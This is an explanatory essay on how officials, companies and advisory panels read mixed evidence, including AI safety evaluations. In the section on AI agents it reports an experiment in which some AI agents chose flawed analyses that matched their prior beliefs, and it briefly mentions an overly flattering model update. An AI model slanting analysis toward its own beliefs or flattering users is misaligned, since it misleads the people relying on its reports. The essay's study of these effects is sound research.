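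Guess and Coppock (2020) later reused the procedure with updated materials in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. One of the studies that participants read compares ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair has the death penalty. In eight of the pairs, the state with the death penalty has the higher murder rate. Participants first read a short summary of the study and say how it has changed their views. They then read about the method, the results and some criticisms, rate how good and how persuasive the study is, and say again how their views have changed.

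In the original experiment, Lord and colleagues found that supporters and opponents both rated the study that favored their own side, and its procedures, as more convincing. Both groups also reported that their beliefs had shifted further toward their own side. The researchers concluded that giving opposing groups the same mixed evidence can push them further apart.

The finding about ratings has held up well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies on two controversial issues. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) showed how it happens. Participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker.

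It is less certain that the two camps moved apart, partly because the students reported their own changes of mind. A supporter who has just criticised an opposing study may sincerely say that she now favours the death penalty more strongly, yet mark the same point on a scale as she did an hour earlier. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, published in 1996, also distinguishes true polarisation, in which people with moderate views become more extreme, from cases in which neutral people adopt moderate views, perhaps because nobody had made them think about the question before. It found that true polarisation did occur, but infrequently.

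Another weakness of the original design was that every student read one study from each side, so the effect of each study couldn't be separated. Guess and Coppock randomly varied the mix, so some people read two studies on the same side. Among roughly 500 participants with moderate initial views, each study in favour of deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study against lowered it by about the same amount. Among the 121 conservatives, each study against deterrence lowered belief by half a point. The researchers also looked for backlash in many subgroups and on other topics. They found one hint of it, among people who didn't care much about gun control, but it disappeared once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

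If two officials with opposite views read the same mixed AI evaluation, they will probably disagree about which of its findings are sound. Reading it is much less likely to make either official's views more extreme.

### Danish politicians and a table with one right answer

Laboratory experiments on students may not reliably show how people who handle evidence for a living behave. In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, and 954 took part in a survey that contained several experiments. The councillors first answered questions about whether public or private organisations should provide public services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics.

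Later in the survey, some respondents saw a small table showing the numbers of satisfied and unsatisfied parents at two fictitious schools, and had to say which school performed better. They needed to compare rates, because raw counts can mislead. For example, a school with 150 satisfied parents and 50 unsatisfied ones has more satisfied parents than a school with 84 and 16, but a lower satisfaction rate (75% compared with 84%). The real table had the same two rates, so there was only one correct answer.

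Some councillors saw a table with neutral labels, such as A and B for the schools, while others saw the labels "public" and "private". With neutral labels, 73 to 77% answered correctly, whether the table was about schools or road maintenance, and their political views made no significant difference. With the "public" and "private" labels, 84 to 98% of the councillors whose views agreed most strongly with the table answered correctly, compared with 38 to 61% of those whose views conflicted with it most strongly. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed a similar, slightly weaker pattern.

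These percentages are estimates for councillors at the ends of the attitude scale, so the typical councillor was less biased. The answers also had no consequences, so some respondents may have used a factual question to express support for their side, and might have read the table more carefully before an actual vote.

Another experiment in the survey tested whether more evidence would help. Councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using figures for one, three or five kinds of injury. One provider always had the better success rate, about 83% against 75%. The researchers expected the extra figures to make the right answer harder to deny. But when the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors most and least sympathetic to private provision grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five.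 Most of the increase came from councillors who liked the answer, whose share of correct answers rose from 77% to 92%, while those who disliked it hardly improved.

This result is weaker than the first. The increase was statistically significant only when the private provider was better and only in the comparison between one set of figures and five, and the researchers didn't find it among ordinary citizens. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that adding more test results to a briefing will persuade a sceptical minister.

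### When politicians have to justify their reading

A second team studied 889 Danish councillors to test whether politicians read evidence more carefully when they have to defend their conclusions. The data probably came from the same survey as the first team's, since both teams invited the same 2,445 people at the same time, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent.

The task was again to say which of two suppliers, this time of elder care, had more satisfied users. When councillors didn't have to justify their choice, an estimated 92% of those who liked the correct answer most got it right, compared with 57% of those who liked it least. Other councillors knew beforehand that they would have to write an argument for their choice. In that group the figures were 98% and 44%, a gap of 54 percentage points rather than 35.

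Among ordinary Danes, the same requirement seemed to shrink the gap from 51 points to 34, although the evidence for that change was marginal (p = 0.09).

Laziness doesn't explain the politicians' result. In a separate experiment with 718 councillors, those who had to justify their answers spent about a fifth longer looking at the information. The researchers suspected that the job teaches politicians to defend positions. In an exploratory analysis, the requirement had no effect on councillors first elected the year before, but it made longer-serving ones more biased. These experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when the figures suited them, and wrote more often about other things, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't.

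The wording of the task may have contributed to the result, because asking councillors what they would emphasise to persuade somebody who preferred the other supplier encouraged them to argue a case. A minister who has to explain to an auditor how she weighed a report might behave differently, but the experiment didn't test that. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a hearing or a press conference makes politicians read evidence more accurately. Techniques that make people argue against their own conclusion are a different kind of remedy and have been tested separately.

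### Good news, bad news and wide intervals

The Danish tables had a correct answer, but officials more often have to decide how far a new, uncertain result should change an estimate they already hold. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied this with 400 people, most of them recruited at workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

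Participants considered hypothetical programmes, such as cash payments to families, that might raise school enrolment from 90%. They first assigned probabilities to the possible effects, which showed what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw results from two studies, including an unexpectedly good or bad result. The results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Finally, participants assigned the probabilities again.

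The researchers could then compare each answer with what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would recommend. In the simplest case, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate),

where k is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study result. The more precise the study is compared with what the reader already knew, the closer k gets to 1 and the further the estimate should move.

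Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study reports 5 points. If the study's standard error is 1, the weight on its result, k, is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the official should move to 4.6. If the standard error is 4, k is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the official should move to 3.4. Someone who ignores the standard errors and always goes halfway would end up at 4.0 both times, underreacting to the precise study and overreacting to the noisy one.

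Vivalt and Coville's participants responded less to the width of the intervals than Bayes' rule recommends, and they updated more on good news than on bad. In this setting, the two biases together could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an unbiased reader with the same starting beliefs would, and to place the true effect within a range 31% narrower.

People can overlook how precise evidence is even when they have no preferred conclusion. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes how people read too much into weak information, which makes their beliefs too extreme and too volatile. For example, such a reader would treat a 20-point gain in an uplift trial with 40 novices much like the same gain in a trial with thousands. An official already worried about AI would become too worried after seeing the small trial, and one who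 saw a small reassuring trial would relax too much.

Whether people give more weight to good news is less settled. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found a strong difference between reactions to good and bad news, but noted that earlier researchers disagree about its size and direction. In another experiment, people gave more weight to bad news. They updated their beliefs just as unevenly when the news was neither good nor bad, so wishful thinking is a doubtful explanation.

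Readers also differ in which results they welcome. According to *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, people who strongly believed in man-made climate change revised their beliefs far more when told that warming would probably be worse than expected than when told it would be milder. Motivated readers of AI evaluations therefore don't necessarily lean towards reassurance. An official who has warned for years about AI-assisted attacks may find an alarming result easier to accept than a comforting one.

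Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, aid staff and researchers, but with only about 84 policymakers in the study, they could have missed a moderate one. The groups did differ in their starting beliefs. Policymakers expected larger effects and were more certain of them, even though they were less familiar with the programmes than the researchers were.

### Officials who mostly read the evidence correctly

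In *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the Danish results by testing whether civil servants in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, would also misread an unwelcome table. They invited all 1,556 Flemish government officials with policy responsibilities, and 438 completed the survey in the summer of 2022. The task was nearly the same as in the Danish research. The officials saw satisfaction rates of 83% and 75% for two providers of road maintenance or elderly care, but they had to imagine they were writing policy advice.

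Most officials picked the better provider. When the providers had neutral names, about 11% of officials picked the wrong one. When the providers were labeled "public" and "private", 10.8% chose wrongly when the private provider was better (about 12 out of 111) and 5.5% did when the public one was better (about 6 out of 110). The difference between these last two rates could easily be due to chance.

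Officials who favoured public services were not especially likely to overlook a good private provider. Compared with the neutral version, the result was in the opposite direction. This shouldn't count as evidence of reverse bias, because it partly reflects a puzzling link between political views and errors in one of the neutral groups, where views should have made no difference. In a second experiment, on student housing, telling officials that politicians had little, some or strong interest in their advice had no significant effect either.

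Migchelbrink and colleagues concluded that their results offered limited support for motivated reasoning. They acknowledged that their sample of 438 people was large enough to detect medium or large effects, but not necessarily small ones. It would probably still have revealed a gap as wide as the one among the Danish councillors.

Nathan Lee's survey of American state and local policymakers is also more encouraging, since its respondents moved towards expert evidence. It contradicts the Danish findings less directly than it may seem to, because Lee tested whether beliefs move in the right direction, as they did in Guess and Coppock's experiments, while the Danish experiments tested whether people could say which of two providers had done better. A councillor could move some way towards an unwelcome finding and still misread a table comparing providers.

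Arithmetic skill may partly explain the difference between Denmark and Flanders. Nearly nine in ten Flemish officials solved the neutral version, compared with about three in four Danish councillors. People who find the arithmetic easy guess less often, and preferences can most easily influence an answer when someone is guessing.

The jobs also differ, since voters elect councillors to hold certain views, while governments expect civil servants to keep theirs out of the analysis. Migchelbrink and colleagues cite research in which judges and lawyers showed no significant sign that politics affected their legal judgements, which suggests that professional training can limit bias within a profession's own subject. But they also cite a study in which local politicians and officials were about equally biased when choosing between local and outside suppliers, so training can't be the whole explanation.

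Decisions about AI differ from all these tasks in ways that could strengthen or weaken bias. A mixed evaluation has no single correct answer that a reader can calculate, which leaves more room for readers' preferences to affect their interpretation. But many ministers have probably held their opinions about AI risk for less time than Danish councillors have held theirs about privatisation. Migchelbrink and colleagues also mention research in which politicians paid more attention to accuracy when an issue was politically prominent and technically complex, as AI safety is.

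### Disagreement without bias

Two people can read the same report, reason correctly and still disagree because they started with different beliefs. Suppose the test described earlier, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, has just flagged a new model. One official believes that about 5% of models like this one are dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, she would expect the test to flag 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Since 40 of the 135 flagged models would be dangerous, she puts the probability that the new model is dangerous at about 30%.

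One official believes that 5% of such models are dangerous, and her colleague believes that half are. Out of 1,000 models, he would expect the test to flag 400 of the 500 dangerous ones and 50 of the 500 harmless ones, so he puts the chance that a flagged model is dangerous at 89%. She thinks the result is probably a false alarm, while he wants to stop the launch. Each may suspect the other of ignoring the evidence, although both took it fully into account and became more worried. They could usefully argue about why their starting estimates differ.

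Different levels of trust can even make people's estimates of risk move in opposite directions after they read the same report. Suppose two officials both think there is a 30% chance a model is dangerous, and its developer publishes a special report that found no dangerous capability. The first official trusts the developer. She thinks it would publish such a report for 90% of harmless models but only 20% of dangerous ones, so her estimate falls to about 9%. The second official suspects the developer publishes special reports mainly when it has something to hide. He thinks it would publish one for 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones, so his estimate rises to about 39%.

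Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue on theoretical grounds that people can move apart like this even when they evaluate evidence without bias. In the death penalty experiment, too, a student with good reason to believe that the death penalty deters murder has some reason to suspect a mistake in a study that found the opposite, so rating that study lower is not necessarily a sign of bias.

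Anyone can defend a reading by appealing to prior beliefs, so the best check is how the same person would have reacted to the opposite result. If the suspicious official believes what he says about the developer, the absence of a special report should reassure him and, on his own numbers, lower his estimate from 30% to about 10%. If he would also have treated that absence as a sign of danger, no prior belief can justify his reading, because he would have become more worried whatever happened. The same check applies to the trusting official. On her numbers, the absence of a report should raise her estimate to about 77%, and if she would have explained it away as a scheduling problem, she too is protecting a conclusion.

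This check is hard to run after everyone has seen the results, which is one reason to ask people beforehand what each result would mean to them. Researchers can also choose questions that leave little room for prior beliefs. In the Danish study, the researchers told councillors to judge the schools only by the figures in front of them, so a general belief about private schools shouldn't have affected the answer. They therefore thought motivated reasoning was the more likely explanation, though they couldn't rule out that some councillors drew on what they already knew. They also argued that prior beliefs couldn't explain why politics mattered more when councillors had more figures.

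Bias and honest differences probably both affect how officials read evidence, often in the same person. An adviser who always assumes one explanation when a minister disagrees will miss cases of the other, such as a minister who knows something relevant about the source or one who changes standards to suit the result.

### Incentives and sunk commitments in companies

Councillors lost nothing by misreading a table about fictitious schools, but a manager who accepts an unwelcome safety result may have to delay a product on which colleagues have worked for a year. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) describe how managers, after a launch, fit weak negative signals into a story that preserves the original plan, give positive signals too much weight, and sometimes keep a failing product going even after they get better information about its prospects.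 De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to sunk investments and internal politics rather than a lack of expertise, and they argue that better data won't solve the problem while the incentives remain. Their framework draws on earlier research about new products in general and doesn't include an experiment on AI companies.

A sunk cost is money that a company can't recover whatever it does next. Suppose a developer has spent $500 million on a model. It expects to earn another $100 million by releasing the model early, but also to pay $150 million for damage the release causes. Delay is better by $50 million, and the $500 million is irrelevant because it is gone either way. But the executive who approved the spending might see delay as an admission that he wasted the money, and he will be tempted to find the estimate of damage unconvincing.

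Incentives can change what people report without changing what they believe. An executive may understand an evaluation and still quote only the favourable half to the board. Another may persuade himself that the unfavourable half is unreliable. Both would write the same memo, but a clearer report could help only the second. OpenAI's decision to launch its overly flattering GPT-4o update is consistent with either explanation, and also with an honest belief that data from many users were worth more than a few testers' impressions.

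Commitments can bias people towards alarm as well. A government institute that has spent two years building a test for biological weapons risk has a reason to find its results important, and a campaigner who has predicted a disaster would find it awkward to say the danger was smaller than expected. They have usually invested more reputation than money, but reputation can be just as hard to give up. Incentives can also favour accuracy. A company that expects to pay for an accident, or an institute that expects others to check its work, has a selfish reason to get the answer right.

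### AI agents that follow their prior beliefs

AI agents already do some of this reading, and the outside researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face relied on them for much of their analysis. De Freitas and colleagues think an AI system may help avoid these problems because it has no pride invested in past decisions, so it can report complaints about a favourite feature as prominently as praise. But they also warn that a fluent AI summary is easy to quote selectively. They knew of no direct test of which effect is stronger when companies use such summaries.

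In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested whether four AI agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, read evidence neutrally. He first measured each agent's prior beliefs by asking it many times which of two claims was more likely. All four rated alcohol as much more likely than COVID-19 vaccination to cause throat cancer. They also rated manipulation as more likely in Venezuela's 2024 election than in that year's US election.

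Yang then gave the agents made-up data to analyse, changing only the labels between runs. In the medical task, an agent received 20,000 synthetic patient records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled alcohol in some runs, vaccination in others and "X" in the rest. He collected 1,800 runs across tasks on medicine, elections and forecasting military conflicts.

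Yang built a harmful effect into the medical data. An agent could find it by adjusting for differences between patients that existed before the exposure. If the agent made the mistake of also adjusting for later doctor's visits and medication, the effect shrank or disappeared. Claude, Gemini and GLM consistently concluded that the exposure was harmful when it was labeled as alcohol, but not when it was labeled as the vaccine. Claude relied on the flawed analysis in 6% of its alcohol runs and 66% of its vaccine runs.

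This could still be reasonable, because real evidence gives an analyst good grounds to be more suspicious of data that link a vaccine to cancer than of data that link alcohol to it. To test whether the agents were doing something less reasonable, Yang made a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same flawed analysis created a false link to cancer. An agent that simply believed vaccine data needed this kind of adjustment would have chosen the flawed analysis for vaccines again. Instead, two agents, Gemini and GLM, reversed the pattern. They chose it in 12% and 20% of their alcohol runs respectively, where it supported what they already believed, and in none of their vaccine runs.

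Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which seems about right because the evidence from the election and military tasks was weaker, and in the second dataset the differences were smaller and Claude never chose the flawed analysis. An agent could also produce this pattern without wanting anything in the way a politician does, since it may have learned from human writing to keep checking surprising results and accept expected ones.

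Clearer instructions helped GLM recognise the harmful effect in the vaccine runs. Its rate rose from 12% in the original runs to 28% when Yang specified which effect he wanted to measure, and to 46% when he also stressed that the visits and medication came after the exposure. The rate in the alcohol runs stayed at 100%, so a gap of 54 percentage points remained even with detailed instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better without such help. Its yes-or-no conclusions hardly changed with the labels in the medical and military tasks, apparently because it often applied the same analytical rule whatever the intermediate results were. The labels still had some effect on its conclusions about elections.

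Yang didn't ask the agents to read AI evaluations, so it is an extrapolation to say that they would judge the same report more favourably if it were about one developer's model rather than another's. But an adviser who asks an agent to summarise a mixed report usually wants to know what the report contains. If the agent adds its own beliefs, the adviser may mistake them for findings and then add his own prior beliefs. He can check for this by replacing the company's name with a neutral one, running the summary again and comparing the two summaries, though an agent might still recognise a well-known model from its scores.

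## How advisory panels handle disagreement in the evidence

A panel can produce a selective account of the evidence even when every member reads honestly. Members can check one another's bias by objecting when a colleague dismisses an unwelcome finding, but only if they know about the finding and get a chance to raise it. Whoever writes the mandate decides which questions the panel will answer, whoever appoints the members decides what knowledge they bring, and staff choose the papers. The members then tend to discuss what they have in common, and finish by looking for wording that all of them can sign.

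### When nobody holds the whole case

Suppose a company asks three specialists whether to release a model to everyone or only to vetted customers. They all know the three findings that favour general release: the model scored below the company's threshold, its filter blocked most harmful requests, and a competitor already sells something similar. Four findings favour restricting access. All three specialists know that outsiders got past the previous model's safeguards. But only the biologist knows of a small trial in which the model helped novices, only the security specialist knows that the filter works badly in some languages, and only the lawyer knows that a reseller won't share its customers' records.

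| | Findings for general release | Findings for restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist knows | 3 | 2 |
| Security specialist knows | 3 | 2 |
| Lawyer knows | 3 | 2 |
| All three know between them | 3 | 4 |

Suppose each specialist on a panel has seen only part of the evidence. If every finding counts equally, the part each has seen favours general release, so they would vote for it unanimously, even though the full evidence favours restriction. Psychologists call this distribution of evidence a hidden profile. It can just as easily hide the case for release, if all members have read the same alarming results and each knows a different reason to discount them.

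Stasser and Titus (1985) began this line of research with *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students to choose between three fictitious candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities. When every student received all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's good qualities among the students, so that each saw only some, fewer than a quarter of groups chose that candidate. The students could tell each other everything they knew, but they mostly talked about what they all knew already.

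Simple chance explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact has probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the probability that it comes up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 30%, a finding that all three specialists know comes up 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a finding that only one knows. Each specialist would see restriction as the stronger option only after hearing both of her colleagues' private findings. If the mentions are independent, her chance of hearing both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

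*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile, where members must pool what they separately know to identify the best option, were eight times less likely to find it than groups in which everyone had full information. If that figure is a ratio of odds, the usual measure for combining yes-or-no results, then when 80% of fully informed groups succeed, about a third of the others do. Groups did equally well in person and through computers. They did better when they discussed more of the information that only one member held.

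Professionals show the same habit. In *Diagnosing Groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) showed the members of 24 medical teams different versions of a patient interview and then asked each team for a diagnosis. The teams were more likely to discuss facts that every member had seen than facts that only some had seen, and they brought up the shared facts earlier.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for a typical panel. The researchers arranged the facts so that the shared ones favored the wrong answer, and nobody knows how often that happens in practice. If members' private findings support the same conclusion as the shared ones, discussing mostly the shared ones does little harm. Real panels also have weeks to read, while most experimental groups had less than an hour to talk. But a real panel has no known correct answer to check against, so it may never find out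 that it missed something.

### Panels that agree before they meet

A panel can also ask for more evidence, and what it asks for depends partly on whether its members already agree. In *Biased Information Search in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues (2000) let groups choose further articles to read after their members had reached preliminary decisions. Groups whose members had all chosen the same option asked mainly for articles that supported it, while divided groups chose a more even mix of supporting and opposing articles. Individuals show a similar bias when they check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Agreement within a group seems to strengthen this bias, presumably because members take each other's views as confirmation.

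Disagreement can improve a group's decision even when no member starts with the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates in a hidden profile, a task in which members must pool their information to find the best option. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when no member initially preferred the right candidate, and better still when one did. The divided groups had more intense discussions, which brought out more of the relevant facts. The experiment used real differences of opinion, and assigning someone to disagree is a separate technique with its own evidence.

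The order of discussion matters for a similar reason. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. A chair who opens by asking for everyone's preference will save time, but members may then read the remaining papers less carefully. It is probably better to ask each member first what they know that isn't in the papers, and to leave preferences until later.

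### Three panels with different masters

Panels that advise on AI differ greatly in their independence and in what they can see. They include OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's internal safety leaders, and the large group of experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The newest is the US Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. The table draws on the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Bengio and colleagues' account of their own process, and press reports about the Force.

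| | Safety Advisory Group | International AI Safety Report | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | OpenAI's leadership | Britain chose the chair; governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel | The president |
| What it may see | Unpublished test results and safeguard plans | Mainly published research | Government intelligence, and whatever companies report |
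| Whether it publishes dissent | No | It describes disagreements, without names | No known provision |
| Who can overrule it | The chief executive, and then the board | The chair has the last word on the text | The president |

OpenAI's advisory group sees more information about any single model than the other panels do. It bases its judgement on two staff reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, and staff choose which tests to describe and how. The group can ask for deeper research or an outside opinion, which is a useful protection, but it has to suspect that something is missing before it asks. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, can decide without waiting for the group's judgement, and the board can reverse that decision.

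The public normally sees only the group's conclusion. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini stated that the group had reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold in any category. The same card warned that OpenAI's models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. On a question that close, a reader would want to know whether the group was unanimous, but outsiders can't tell. OpenAI's framework provides for an internal record of the group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary.

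### How the International AI Safety Report words a disagreement

The experts behind the international report have much more independence but much less access. Over 30 writers had full discretion over the content, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society then commented on a consolidated version, and the writers took up comments "where appropriate". A government can therefore object to a sentence but can't remove it. The listed nominators include China, India and the European Union but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities and research groups.

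The International AI Safety Report openly selects much of its evidence according to its mandate. World leaders at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for evidence on AI safety, so the report concentrates on risks and mentions benefits briefly. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition included. Bengio and colleagues explain that other bodies, including a new United Nations panel, cover the wider subject. This division of labour is sensible, but a minister who reads only this report could conclude that experts worry more about novel weapons than about biased decisions, when the report omits bias because of its narrower scope.

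The senior advisers hold a wide range of views on AI risk. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is better understood as a normal technology. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about catastrophic risks, and this could tilt the text towards alarm because he has ultimate responsibility for it. The many reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, help counter that, though companies also have an interest in the wording.

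People with such different views can agree on a text if its wording is broad enough. The executive summary treats it as plausible that, up to 2030, AI development could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Hardly anyone could object to this, because it excludes so little. A minister deciding whether to build a testing institute would want to know how likely each path is and how the experts differ on this. The report partly supplies this information elsewhere, introducing scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers a more specific range of outcomes.

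The summary's sentence about biological weapons also leaves the level of risk unclear. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. An expert who puts the chance of such help at 2% and one who puts it at 60% could both accept that phrase. The summary is clearer on scams and fraud, where it describes individual harms as well documented but data on how common they are as limited. Experts who disagree can accept that wording too, but readers can see which part is uncertain.

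A disclaimer adds that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. This lets people contribute without endorsing every line, but readers can't tell whether Hinton and Narayanan agreed on a particular paragraph or only tolerated it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the leaders of his task force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials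 to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. POLITICO had obtained a copy earlier. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which relays POLITICO's account in Croatian, lists what the Force must cover in a report on AI risks: threats to civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. None of the published accounts lists the consequences of too little regulation as a separate subject. Much of a report on AI risks would cover them anyway, but members are more likely to research a question that somebody has explicitly asked. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) presents one item on the list, excessive regulation,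 as the group's purpose.

Other instructions also narrow the possible answers. Officials described industry as the main way to manage risks, and the charter calls for improvements to the federal response under existing legal powers. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. But according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

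The group's leaders stated their preferences early. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", and Kupor told CNBC three days before the first meeting that the goal was to keep winning and to do so responsibly. Trump, who will receive the report, had called fears about AI a "hoax", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). If the experiments on early preferences apply here, a junior official with an alarming finding now has to raise it against the known views of the chair, a vice chair and the president. However, MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor also wants the government to check companies' safety claims independently instead of waiting for the companies to vouch for themselves.

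The Force also asked another panel, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The order that set up the council (White House, 2025, *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*) lets the president appoint its outside members, who must have "diverse perspectives and expertise". The Express Tribune (2026) named Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison, AMD's Lisa Su and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin among the first 13 members. PC Gamer observed that the group was more business-oriented than earlier councils, which had more academics and researchers.

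These people know a great deal about AI, possibly including things no academic knows. Several also lead companies that would bear the cost of stricter rules. Even if they all judge honestly, their conclusions could lean one way, because people who build and sell AI will know more about the costs of a rule than about, say, how a local health department would handle an engineered outbreak. The venture capitalist David Sacks co-chairs the council and also advises the Force, which should help the two groups share information but makes the council's report a less independent check. The Force also plans to consult consumer groups and civil liberties advocates, whose advice is more likely to have an effect if its members hear it before they have settled on a view.

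No public sign of the Force's own report had appeared by early December 2026. If the 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter, the report is due around 12 February 2027, though Wiles can extend the work or hand it to an agency. Published accounts of the charter don't mention a duty to publish. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on 4 December that AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and wanted an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January. If the committee first meets on that date, the Force would have less than two weeks to learn from it before a 12 February deadline.

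### Whether a panel should agree on its wording

The best argument for a single agreed text is that busy people can use it. A minister with six expert opinions has to judge between them, which is the job she gave the panel because she couldn't do it herself. Agreement between people who usually disagree is also informative. If Hinton and Narayanan both endorsed a specific claim about cyberattacks, they would persuade many readers whom neither could persuade alone.

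Governments give a text further authority when they approve it. Member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for any of them to dispute the science later. The international AI report has no such step, so its writers had more freedom, but any government that dislikes a finding can cite the report's disclaimer.

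Relying on agreement can also lead a panel to understate uncertainty. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out the possibility of much faster ice-sheet flow, because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to agree on a number. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the panel had given policymakers too narrow a picture by setting aside what it couldn't agree on. The IPCC did state the exclusion, but the range was easier to quote than the caveat. Its next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate for faster ice flow and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres, although it also used different emissions scenarios.

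An AI panel could lose information in the same way. Suppose ten members estimate the probability that a model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon. Six say 5% and four say 40%. The average is 19%, though no member gave that estimate. After one member objects to "likely" in the draft and another objects to "unlikely", the panel settles on a statement that the possibility can't be excluded. A panel whose ten members all say 19% could publish the same statement.

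A minister who would restrict the model at 30% can't tell from that statement that four of the first panel's ten experts would have told her to act. She also can't see how far apart the experts are, which may be the most useful fact the panel has. A gap between 5% and 40% suggests that some members know something the others don't, or are making different assumptions, and another meeting might reveal the reason. The second panel has less reason to meet again, unless its members agree only because they all read the same papers.

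When a panel publishes its disagreements, outsiders can quote whichever side suits them. If the panel splits six to four, a company can cite the majority and a campaigner the minority. If only one member of ten disagrees, a journalist may still give both sides equal space. A panel that expects this has a legitimate reason to settle its differences in private, especially when they are small or concern a point that wouldn't change the decision.

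When the difference between the estimates would change the decision, as it would for the minister with a 30% limit, the panel should report it. Members can still agree on most of the text. In this case, one more sentence would be enough to give the two estimates, how many members hold each, and the assumption they disagree about.

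## Agreeing in advance what each result would mean

The minister in the last example could use a split panel because she already knew she would restrict the model at 30%. Decision-makers rarely choose such a number before the evidence arrives. If they choose it afterwards, they know which decision each number would lead to, and someone who wants to launch can sincerely conclude that the limit should have been 50% all along.

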